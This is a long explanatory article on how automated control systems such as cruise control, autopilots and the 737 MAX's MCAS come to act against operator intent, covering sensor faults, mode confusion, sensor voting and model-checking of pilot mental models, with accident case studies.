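# How automated control systems act against operator intent: failure modes, objective design and opaque oversight

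## Control loops, operators and where behaviour departs from intent

An automated control system measures a physical process and acts on it without a person choosing each action. Examples include autopilots, car cruise controls, systems that shut down a ship's engine to save it from damage, and relays that disconnect a generator from a power grid. The operator is the person who usually stays responsible for the result, such as a pilot, driver, ship's engineer or control-room worker. Operator intent is the result that person wants, and a system acts against it when its actions produce a different result. This does not imply that the machine has a will. For example, a thermostat with a bad sensor can act against the intent of the person who set it.

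Automated control systems exist because they do many jobs better than people do. Cockpit automation has greatly reduced errors caused by pilot fatigue, and it navigates more precisely and consistently than a person flying by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Curry acknowledged that automation brought many real benefits, and argued that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be. A decade later, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener reported that the equipment worked "as advertised" and very reliably, but that it also allowed new and more serious kinds of human error. Because automation has these benefits, describing its failures is not an argument for abandoning it.

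### One loop, with numbers

Cruise control is about the simplest case. Chrysler offered it as an option on the Imperial from 1958, according to Caltech's teaching page *Cruise control*. In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulate a version for a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear, with a set speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

In cruise control, the process is the motion of the car. A sensor measures the speed, and the system uses the measurement to form a state estimate, its internal picture of the process, which here is a single number. The objective is the set speed. A control law turns the estimate and the objective into an action. It subtracts the measured speed from the set speed to get the error, then uses the error to compute a throttle position. An actuator moves the throttle, the car speeds up or slows down, and the sensor measures the speed again, which closes the loop.

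The control law in the simulation has two terms:

throttle = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × accumulated error

The error is in metres per second, the accumulated error is its sum over time, and the throttle runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). On a flat road, a throttle of 0.17 holds the car at 20 m/s. The error is then zero, so the whole 0.17 comes from the accumulated term. If the road then tilts upwards by 4 degrees and the speed drops to 19.5 m/s, the error of 0.5 immediately adds 0.25 to the throttle, bringing it to 0.42. If the shortfall lasts four seconds, the accumulated term adds another 0.2. In Murray and Åström's run, the throttle goes from 0.17 to almost fully open, and the speed drops by less than 1 m/s and returns to 20 m/s after 20 seconds.

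The accumulated term lets the car hold its set speed throughout the climb. In the model, holding 20 m/s on that slope takes a throttle of about 0.69. If the control law only added 0.5 times the speed error to the original throttle of 0.17, the extra throttle would last only as long as the error did, so the car would climb the whole hill at about 19 m/s.

On a 6-degree hill the throttle reaches its limit, but the control law keeps accumulating error and computes a throttle setting beyond that limit. Unless the designer has added a correction, the accumulated excess holds the throttle open after the car has regained its speed, and the car overshoots. The computed throttle setting no longer matches the actual one, even though no part has failed.

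### The operator as a second controller

The same diagram also applies to people. In the version Leveson (2026) uses to analyse accidents in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a controller may be a human or a machine. Either way, it has a model of the process, updates that model from feedback and uses it to choose actions. Engineers call a person's model the mental model. Leveson says that operators in modern plants seldom work on the process directly any more and instead supervise the automation that does.

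A driver using cruise control acts as a second, much slower controller above it. The driver glances at the speedometer now and then, compares the speed with what seems right for the road and, if they differ, changes the set speed, presses a pedal or switches the system off. The National Research Council's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines this work, supervisory control, as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society divides it into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. In the car, planning and programming take a couple of seconds and the press of a button, and monitoring continues for the rest of the journey.

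With two controllers in place, people ordinarily conflate four things when they talk about what the car was "told to do": what the driver wants (to get home at a sensible speed without hitting anything), what the driver commands (only "hold 20 m/s"), what the system computes (say, a throttle of 0.42), and what the car does. On most journeys these agree closely enough that nobody needs to distinguish them.

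### How the links break

Suppose the speed sensor reads 10 per cent low. The control law opens the throttle until the reading is 20 m/s, when the car is actually doing 22.2 m/s, or 80 km/h. The command and the arithmetic were correct, but the state estimate was wrong. If the speedometer uses the same sensor, it also shows 20 m/s, so the driver can't use it to detect the error.

An unnoticed mode can cause harm even when every sensor is working. A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe how Degani set his cruise control at 40 mph in slow traffic on a wet night. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. The cruise control stayed engaged while his foot overrode it, but the car had no indicator to show this, and by his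 exit he had forgotten about it. The exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill, and ended in a curve into a busy intersection. He lifted his foot, intending to slow down and take the curve gently. When the car dropped just below 40 mph, the cruise control began accelerating it again. The car surged, and Degani lost control of it as it sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty at the time.

This was mode confusion, in which the operator believed the system was in one mode when it was in another. Forgetfulness only partly explains it. Andre and Degani examined each of the system's states and found that the controls looked the same whether the cruise control was merely switched on or was engaged and overridden by the pedal. Even a driver who understood the design perfectly would have had to remember which button he had last pressed to know what would happen when he released the pedal.

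The target itself can also leave out something the operator wants. A simple cruise control tracks only a set speed. If that speed is 20 m/s and a lorry 40 metres ahead is travelling at 16 m/s, the car will reach the lorry in ten seconds. The speed error stays at zero throughout, so the system is performing perfectly by its own measure. Speed is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the driver wants, and it doesn't account for the lorry. Adaptive cruise control also controls following distance, which accounts for the lorry but still not for ice on the road.

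The last way a control loop can fail is through conflicting commands from another controller, which Thomas (2024) lists in *STPA Introduction*, a set of workshop slides on hazard analysis. Suppose a car has a newer cruise control that uses both the throttle and the brakes to hold its speed downhill, and an emergency braking system with its own sensor and objective. The emergency system detects an obstacle and brakes the car to 15 m/s. The car is now 5 m/s below the cruise control's set speed, so the cruise control commands full throttle and no brake. Each system is acting correctly for its own objective. Which command reaches the brakes depends on a priority rule between the two systems, and a designer has to anticipate the need for one. In the car that Andre and Degani describe, pressing the brake pedal disengages the cruise control, but a designer would have to extend that rule to cover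 automatic braking.

### Not seeing it, or not being able to stop it

A driver who notices the car running fast can slow it down and avoid a crash. A fault leads to an accident when the operator does not notice it in time or cannot stop it.

Control theory gives a reason for singling out those two conditions. Thomas takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby four requirements for controlling anything: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to find out its state, and have a model of how it works. A supervising operator nearly always has the goal. An operator who cannot find out the state, or who has the wrong model, does not see the fault, and one who cannot affect the system cannot stop it. Degani did not see the fault in his car for ten miles, and then for a few seconds he could not stop it. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues,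 says that the crews in the aircraft's two fatal accidents could not overcome the effects of MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down.

Researchers who studied airline pilots in the 1980s and 1990s gave the name "automation surprise" to a situation in which something the autoflight system does, or fails to do, surprises the crew (Woods and Sarter, 1998, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*). It begins when a wrong entry, or a mode change the system makes on its own, leaves the crew with a mistaken understanding of what the automation is doing. The crew doesn't notice the mistake until the aircraft behaves oddly. Pilots reported then asking questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest where a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model has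 gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do next is weak.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, makes the idea of an automation surprise precise enough for a computer to work with. Rushby describes both the system and the operator's mental model as sets of states and transitions, then gives them the same inputs. Any divergence between the two is a potential surprise, and a program can search every possible sequence of inputs for one. By this definition, a surprise can exist in a design for years before anyone encounters it.

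How crews discover a gap between the automation's behaviour and their intent strongly affects whether they can still correct it. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly noticed it from what the aircraft did, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By that point there may be too little time to recover. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a later survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, asked how each pilot's most recent surprise had come to light. Of the 176 who answered, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves, 7 per cent had a warning from an alerting system and 5 per cent heard it from the other pilot. The answers do not separate pilots who read a display from pilots who felt the aircraft do something strange, and no survey of this kind can count the surprises that nobody noticed.

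Most surprises do no harm. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) estimated from the same survey that a pilot experiences about three a year, and that fewer than one in ten of these surprises put the aircraft into a state the crew did not want.

### Broken parts and faulty specifications

The sensor that read 10 per cent low was a component failure, because it did not do what its specification required. Degani's cruise control met its specification, but that specification allowed the car to accelerate on an exit ramp with no warning. Replacing the sensor fixes the first car, but the second has no faulty part to replace, and every other car with the same design will do the same thing in the same circumstances.

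Leveson argues that safety engineering developed to deal with broken parts and has been slow to address accidents in which nothing breaks. Software does not wear out, and in Leveson's account it causes accidents when the behaviour its developers intended is unsafe, usually because they made a wrong assumption about the process it controls or did not provide for a state that process could enter.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is the standard example. According to Thomas's slides, the legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, and the jolt produced a brief signal from the touchdown sensors in the footpads, within their design limits. The computer treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as specified, and the craft fell and hit the ground at about 80 km/h. The lander sent back no data from its descent, so this is the probable cause, though the slides present it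 as fact. Nobody could have intervened, because a radio signal takes minutes to travel between Mars and Earth.

The evidence is fuller for the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and gas built up. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit, an automatic protection function closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also stopped the gas from escaping. The operators were not shown how fast the temperature was rising and thought the start-up was going too slowly, so they added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could relieve it, and the reactor exploded. Leveson concludes that the protective devices all worked as designed, but that the design was wrong.

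The two kinds of fault can occur together. A design that lets one bad sensor take the car to 80 km/h unchecked has both a broken part and a poor specification, and Leveson accepts that broken parts still cause accidents. Operators also cannot easily tell which kind of fault they are facing. In the Dutch survey, pilots gave system malfunction as a cause of 63 per cent of their most recent surprises. Because aircraft systems are so reliable, the researchers interpreted this as pilots misunderstanding equipment that was working. They may well be right, but the questionnaire was anonymous, so there is no way to check how many of the reported malfunctions were real.

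## Acting on false data: MCAS and other flight control faults

An aircraft has much less room for error when a sensor gives a false reading like the one that made the cruise control drive too fast. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, one sensor gave a false reading, and an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by pushing the nose down.

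### What MCAS was for

The sensor measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle until the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), the new engines made the control column feel too light to meet the rules in a few unusual situations, such as an approach to a stall or a tight turn at high speed. Boeing chose to correct this with software.

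The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A pilot who pulls or pushes the column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. Tilting the whole stabiliser changes the attitude the aircraft settles into when nobody touches the column, an adjustment pilots call trim. If the stabiliser tilts towards nose-down during a hard turn, the pilot has to pull harder to hold the turn, and the column feels heavier.

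MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed, where the stabiliser has less effect, one activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. At high speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser less. Once the measured angle of attack fell, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Bellamy (2019), summarising the Indonesian accident report, writes that Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees as the aircraft neared completion.

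A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset the control law. If the angle reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS began a new command and measured the new movement from the stabiliser's current position. In a real turn, the sequence ends because the angle soon drops. But if a sensor was stuck on a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again each time the pilot corrected the trim and released the switch, and nothing limited the total movement.

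Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. A switch linked to the column normally blocks automatic nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back, but MCAS had to bypass this switch because Boeing had designed it for when a pilot was pulling back at a high angle of attack.

### Lion Air 610

KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the fullest account of the first crash in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Speed and altitude warnings had appeared on the captain's display on 26 October 2018, and two days later engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair station in Florida had miscalibrated it. The engineers did not detect the error when they installed it.

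On the morning of 29 October the aircraft took off from Jakarta with 189 people. The two angle-of-attack sensors already disagreed by about 21 degrees on the runway. When the nose wheel lifted at 06:20, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an approaching stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. Because the aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to correct speed and altitude readings, the captain's instruments no longer matched the first officer's. The first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed. The controller answered 900 feet, while the captain's display read 790 feet and the first officer's read 1,040.

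MCAS had not yet activated, because the flaps were still out. At 06:22:33 they finished retracting, and the stabiliser began to move nose-down. The trim went from 6.1 units to 3.8 in about ten seconds. The pilots then trimmed nose-up for five seconds, which brought it back only to 4.7. The aircraft descended at up to 3,570 feet per minute and lost about 600 feet.

That first exchange left the trim 1.4 units lower. Four such exchanges would have taken it from 6.1 units to 0.5. A pilot could prevent this by holding the switch long enough to reverse the whole movement, but would have had to do so every time, and MCAS would push again five seconds after each release. The FAA found that after several uncorrected activations a crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators alone.

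Just before the nose-up trim, the captain called for the flaps to come out again. Extending them removed one of the conditions for MCAS, though neither pilot could have known this. MCAS was active again later in the flight, so the flaps must have gone back up.

The crew had started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and did not recognise that the stabiliser was running away. KNKT attributed their difficulties partly to the number of alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the many radio exchanges. About ten minutes into the flight, the captain handed control to the first officer, according to *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX, Crew And Maintenance* (2019). MCAS continued to activate, and about a minute later the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

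The accident involved both a broken part and a faulty specification, which allowed one wrong sensor to move the stabiliser again and again.

### The crew of the day before

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October. The control column shook, the instruments disagreed, and the trim system repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew set the stabiliser trim switches on the centre console to "cutout", which shut down the electric trim motor, and completed the flight safely. They did not need to know that MCAS existed, because stopping the motor stops automatic trim commands from any source.

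After landing, this crew reported some of the malfunctions but not the shaking control column or their use of the cutout switches, so neither the engineers nor the next crew received the most useful information.

The FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it with existing procedures. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to adopt a revised version of the runaway stabiliser procedure while Boeing worked on the software. One successful crew was weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly since the next crew, in the same aircraft with the same fault, had failed.

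On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. False data from one angle-of-attack sensor had again activated MCAS. Investigators disagree about how well the crew performed. The FAA grounded the aircraft type three days later. In its 2020 review it adopted a stricter standard, which requires that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

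### What pilots had not been told

KNKT found that the 737 MAX flight manual and the pilots' training contained no information about MCAS. The Lion Air pilots could see the stabiliser moving, but without that information they could not have connected the movement with the flaps, the angle of attack or their own release of the trim switch.

Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. It is hard to judge whether a light would have saved either aircraft. It would have identified the function that was moving the stabiliser, but it would also have added a signal to a cockpit that already had too many, and pilots would have needed to know what MCAS was for the label to help them.

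Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than ten seconds. But the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have. On the flight from Denpasar, the sensors differed by 21 degrees, so a working alert would have appeared. KNKT concluded that engineers could have fixed the fault only by following the maintenance tasks for that alert, but the crew could not report it because their aircraft could not display it.

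### Comparing sensors and taking a vote

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. Comparing their readings would have exposed the fault. If the true angle is 5 degrees and the sensors read 26 and 5, the 21-degree difference is far too large for both sensors to be working. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so a system with two sensors can safely do little more than switch the function off.

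A third sensor makes it possible to continue. Suppose that designers program a voter to use the middle of three readings, and to discard any sensor that differs from the middle by more than 5.5 degrees:

| Situation | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Middle value | Sensor discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True angle 5, all healthy | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | none |
| True angle 5, A reads 21 too high | 26 | 4 | 6 | 6 | A |
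| True angle 15, A and B frozen at 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 2 | C |

With one bad sensor, the middle of the three readings is off by one degree, whereas their average would have been 12. But when two sensors freeze in the same position, the voter selects their reading and discards the only correct one. Voting relies on sensors failing separately, and ice, a shared design flaw or a maintenance error repeated on each sensor can make them fail together.

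Small errors also go undetected. Healthy sensors on opposite sides of a fuselage never agree exactly, so the designer has to allow some difference, and an error smaller than the allowance looks normal. Electrical checks don't catch these errors either, because the circuit of a bent or miscalibrated vane is intact. The computer that passes on the vane's readings therefore labels them valid, and the FAA describes them as "valid erroneous" data.

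Designers add filters that ignore short spikes in sensor data, so that a brief disturbance doesn't make a system discard a good sensor for the rest of a flight, but the filters can also be wrong. On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, pitched down off Western Australia, severely injuring many people. One of its three independent air data units had produced spikes of false data, which got past the filtering in the flight control computers. In a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, Maverick2167 and ignorantAndroid (2025) compared the case with a more recent one, and ignorantAndroid explained that a software bug had let the main flight control computer accept the faulty unit's data although the other two units disagreed. ignorantAndroid attributed the bug to an earlier Airbus change to deal with sensors that disagree when the aircraft flies partly sideways, though an anonymous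 post is weak evidence for that detail.

A flight computer can accept a false spike even when the sensors are healthy. Suppose that when a reading jumps, the computer holds the last good value for one second and then accepts whatever the sensor reads next. A single spike lasting a tenth of a second does no harm, because the reading is back to normal when the second is up. But if another spike arrives exactly one second after the first, the computer accepts it as the true angle. Engineers could repeat a test with single spikes any number of times without finding the problem.

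Designers can apply voting to calculations as well as to sensors. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which three channels perform the same calculation and a voter picks the output. This protects against a fault in one channel, but if all three run the same program and it contains a mistake, they produce the same wrong answer.

### JetBlue 1230

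On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air and clear weather. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the descent after four or five seconds.

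The aircraft has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue told the FAA its engineers had identified the number 2 ELAC as the cause from flight recorder data and replaced it.

Four weeks later, on 28 November 2025, Airbus warned airlines worldwide in its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* that version L104 of the ELAC software left the computer vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command, far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day.

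The order covered about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a software change that took a few hours at most, though some older ones needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Airbus soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus had introduced the withdrawn software to improve protection against loss of control in flight.

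Airbus's explanation, in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, was that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to" the flight controls. This is physically sound, because a high-energy particle that strikes a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset or bit flip. The chip is not damaged, but the program continues with a false number.

But the sun was quiet on the day of the incident. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, who study radiation effects on electronics, wrote in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) that the aircraft would have been exposed to only normal radiation for its altitude. A large solar event occurred on 11 November, twelve days after the incident. In an interview for Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray*, Dyer instead suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as the cause.

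This objection weakens the solar flare explanation more than the bit flip explanation. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, and a rough calculation suggests that they flip bits fairly often. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from a Belgian solar research centre, gives a peak rate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory during the November storm. Ryden and Dyer estimate that radiation was then almost ten times the normal level. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the ordinary rate is about six per hour per gigabyte, and a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error roughly every 170 hours. Across thousands of aircraft, there would be many errors every day, nearly all of them harmless.

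Daniels, a software engineer who worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, also suspects that upsets are common at cruising altitude and that most designs cope with them. The A380 software kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed, so it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not check and that lacked this kind of protection. Airbus has not published enough to confirm this.

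French investigators at BEA wrote in a brief entry, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the pitch-down "likely" happened during an ELAC switchover, when one computer takes over from the other. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, the computer's maker. Their lawyers point out that the French entry does not mention radiation, and they allege that JetBlue already knew of problems with the computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The radiation and switchover accounts are compatible, because a bit flip could have made one computer fail and the nose could have dropped while the other was taking over. The switchover may also have had some other cause, with radiation playing no part.

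The NTSB investigation is still open. Its investigators watched as Thales examined the computers in France, but a bit flip leaves no lasting mark on a chip, so the examination may never show whether one caused the event. The NTSB's preliminary text calls the software design only a possible contributing factor. EASA was equally cautious in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 and allows airlines to install later approved versions. Removing the suspect software was a sensible precaution that took a few hours per aircraft, but the event was so rare that the absence of a repeat since then would not prove the diagnosis.

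### How Boeing changed MCAS

The cause of the MCAS accidents was much better understood, and Boeing could redesign the function to address it. The FAA approved the redesign in November 2020. MCAS remains on the aircraft because, without it or an equivalent, the 737 MAX would not meet the rules on control forces.

The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time with the flaps up, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. The Lion Air sensors differed by 21 degrees and would have failed this test. Losing MCAS is acceptable because an airliner rarely enters the conditions MCAS was designed for. A function the aircraft needs continuously could not switch itself off and would need a third source of data.

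When the two readings are close enough, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result was 5 degrees. If the left sensor still reads 5 and the right one jumps to 9, the result stays at 5. If they read 8 and 9, the result rises to 8. One sensor that wobbles by a few degrees therefore cannot pull the result up and down with it.

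Boeing also removed the reset. MCAS now activates once for each episode of high angle of attack and cannot start again until the measured angle has dropped well below the threshold. If the pilot uses the trim switch during an activation, MCAS pauses and can then add only what remains of the original command, whereas before it could add another 2.5 degrees after the pilot released the switch.

The last change limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. The software compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS if the difference reaches a set limit. Boeing chose the limit so that the pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the column alone, without touching the trim or cutout switches. This protects the aircraft when both sensors are wrong by a similar amount, which comparing the sensors would not detect.

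MCAS can still rely on a single sensor. If the aircraft detects a broken electrical circuit in one of the two sensors, MCAS continues with the other and has no second reading to check it against. A false high reading from the remaining sensor could then make MCAS move the stabilizer, though only once and by no more than 2.5 degrees. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent sensor failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

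## Modes: when the same input does different things

Both 737 MAX accidents began with a false reading, but an automated control system can also act against its operator's intent when every reading is correct, because the effect of an input depends on the system's mode. In Andre and Degani's example, someone watching a video gets a phone call and presses "mute" on a universal remote control. Nothing happens because the remote is still in video-recorder mode, where television commands have no effect.

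On the ground in a Boeing 777, switching on the flight director, which draws steering cues on the pilots' displays, normally selects take-off mode. But if the altitude the pilots have selected is within 20 feet of the altitude on their displays, the same switch can select altitude hold. A bulletin on EASA's website lists this as one possible trigger for a series of events in which 777 crews took off in altitude hold without realising it.

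### Modes as a state machine

Engineers describe modes with a state machine, which lists the states, the events that can occur, and what each event does in each state. In Andre and Degani's analysis, the cruise control that surprised Degani has five states: off, on with no speed set, on with a stored speed but not engaged, engaged but overridden by the accelerator, and actively driving the car.

The driver makes nearly all the changes between these states by pressing a button or pedal. The exception is the change from overridden to active, which the cruise control makes by itself when the car has slowed to the stored speed. Researchers call this an indirect mode change.

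A typical airliner has about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and vertical path, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Pilots sometimes change modes by accident. In a 2007 incident report, a DC-9 captain said the first officer had knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. Modes can also change indirectly, without a pilot's command. Another captain reported a case from the same year in which a 737 flew through another aircraft's wake during a turn and its flight director stopped following the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller intervened, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

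### "Oops, it didn't arm"

To demonstrate his method for finding automation surprises, Rushby used an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was level at 2,100 feet when it received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target, which armed an altitude limit at which the autopilot would stop the climb. He also selected a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began a smooth level-off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the climb-rate wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

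The 5,000-foot altitude limit had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it when it began to level off. The captain then selected a new climb rate, which cancelled the level-off and left nothing to stop the climb. The aircraft flew through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled off at about 5,500.

Two small state tables can represent this, simplified from Rushby's version. Each cell gives the state that follows an event. The first table is for the real autopilot:

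| Current state | Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | Aircraft reaches 5,000 ft | Pilot selects a climb rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, limit off | no change | no change | no change |
| Climbing, limit armed | levelling off | holding 5,000 ft | no change |
| Levelling off | no change | holding 5,000 ft | climbing, limit off |

A pilot could reasonably believe that the climb rate controls how the aircraft climbs, the limit controls where it stops, and the limit stays armed until the aircraft gets there. That gives a shorter table:

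| Current state | Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | Aircraft reaches 5,000 ft | Pilot selects a climb rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, limit off | no change | no change | no change |
| Climbing, limit armed | no change | holding 5,000 ft | no change |

The captain's inputs produce the following states in the two tables:

| Event | Real autopilot | Pilot's understanding | Same result expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
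| Pilot arms the limit | climbing, limit armed | climbing, limit armed | yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 ft | levelling off | climbing, limit armed | yes, both will stop at 5,000 ft |
| Pilot selects a new climb rate | climbing, limit off | climbing, limit armed | **no** |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 ft | climbing, limit off | holding 5,000 ft | **no** |

The pilot's table has no levelling-off state, which causes no problem unless someone changes the climb rate during those few seconds. The two tables diverge at the third event, but the aircraft does nothing unexpected until the fourth. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) shows the same delay in a smaller example. The delay helps explain why crews usually discover a mode problem from the aircraft's behaviour. The only sign of the change on the MD-88's displays was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window,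 and nobody could have read that in a tenth of a second.

### Searching every sequence

A person who already suspects this divergence can find it by hand, but a program called a model checker finds it without being told where to look. It starts with one pair of states, the autopilot's and the pilot's, and applies every possible input. It then does the same for each new pair it reaches, until no new pairs appear. There are infinitely many sequences of inputs, but they keep leading back to the same few pairs, so the search ends. The versions in Rushby's study had between 7 and 14 pairs.

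At each step the program also tests a condition the analyst has written. Here the condition is that the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target altitude exactly when the limit is armed or the autopilot is levelling off. If the condition fails, the program prints the inputs that led to the failure. Rushby's search took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer and printed the captain's sequence.

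Repairing the design was harder. Leveson and Palmer had found the same flaw by reading a formal description of the autopilot, and suggested keeping the limit armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. When Rushby entered this change, the program found a new divergence, in which pressing the altitude-hold button partway up disarmed the limit. A pilot who paused at 3,000 feet and then resumed the climb would again have flown through 5,000. Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the program found a third problem. If the pilot cancelled the limit during the level-off, the aircraft would level off anyway.

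Rushby finally made the autopilot ignore the cancel button during the level-off, and the program found no more divergences between the two descriptions. But the pilot now had a button that did nothing for a few seconds, and Rushby acknowledged that the best solution was not obvious.

He also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the limit is armed. This produced many errors until he added a light that shows when the limit is armed and had the simulated pilot check it before every action.

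The method's main limit is that someone must first write down a plausible mental model, and a clean result means only that the design matches that model. Real mental models are hard to extract and, as Bredereke and Lankenau point out, they change as people learn and forget. Rushby answers that a generic model based on the manual and the displays is enough, because the aim is to find bad designs. The method also doesn't cover the case of a pilot who knows the right rule but is too busy to recall it. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot, so his example shows that the technique works but does not establish what was wrong with that aircraft.

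### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg at night in poor weather, killing 87 people. Its autopilot had two descent modes. In one, the pilots set an angle in degrees, and in the other they set a vertical speed in feet per minute. They entered both numbers in the same place.

According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the crew wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The autopilot was in vertical speed mode, so the same digits commanded 3,300 feet per minute. The two intended figures imply a speed of about 170 knots, at which 3,300 feet per minute is a descent of about 11 degrees. Descending to the ground from 3,000 feet above it would take three minutes at the intended rate but 55 seconds at the actual one. Bredereke and Lankenau think the pilots probably confused the modes because a late course correction from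 the air traffic controller had made them very busy.

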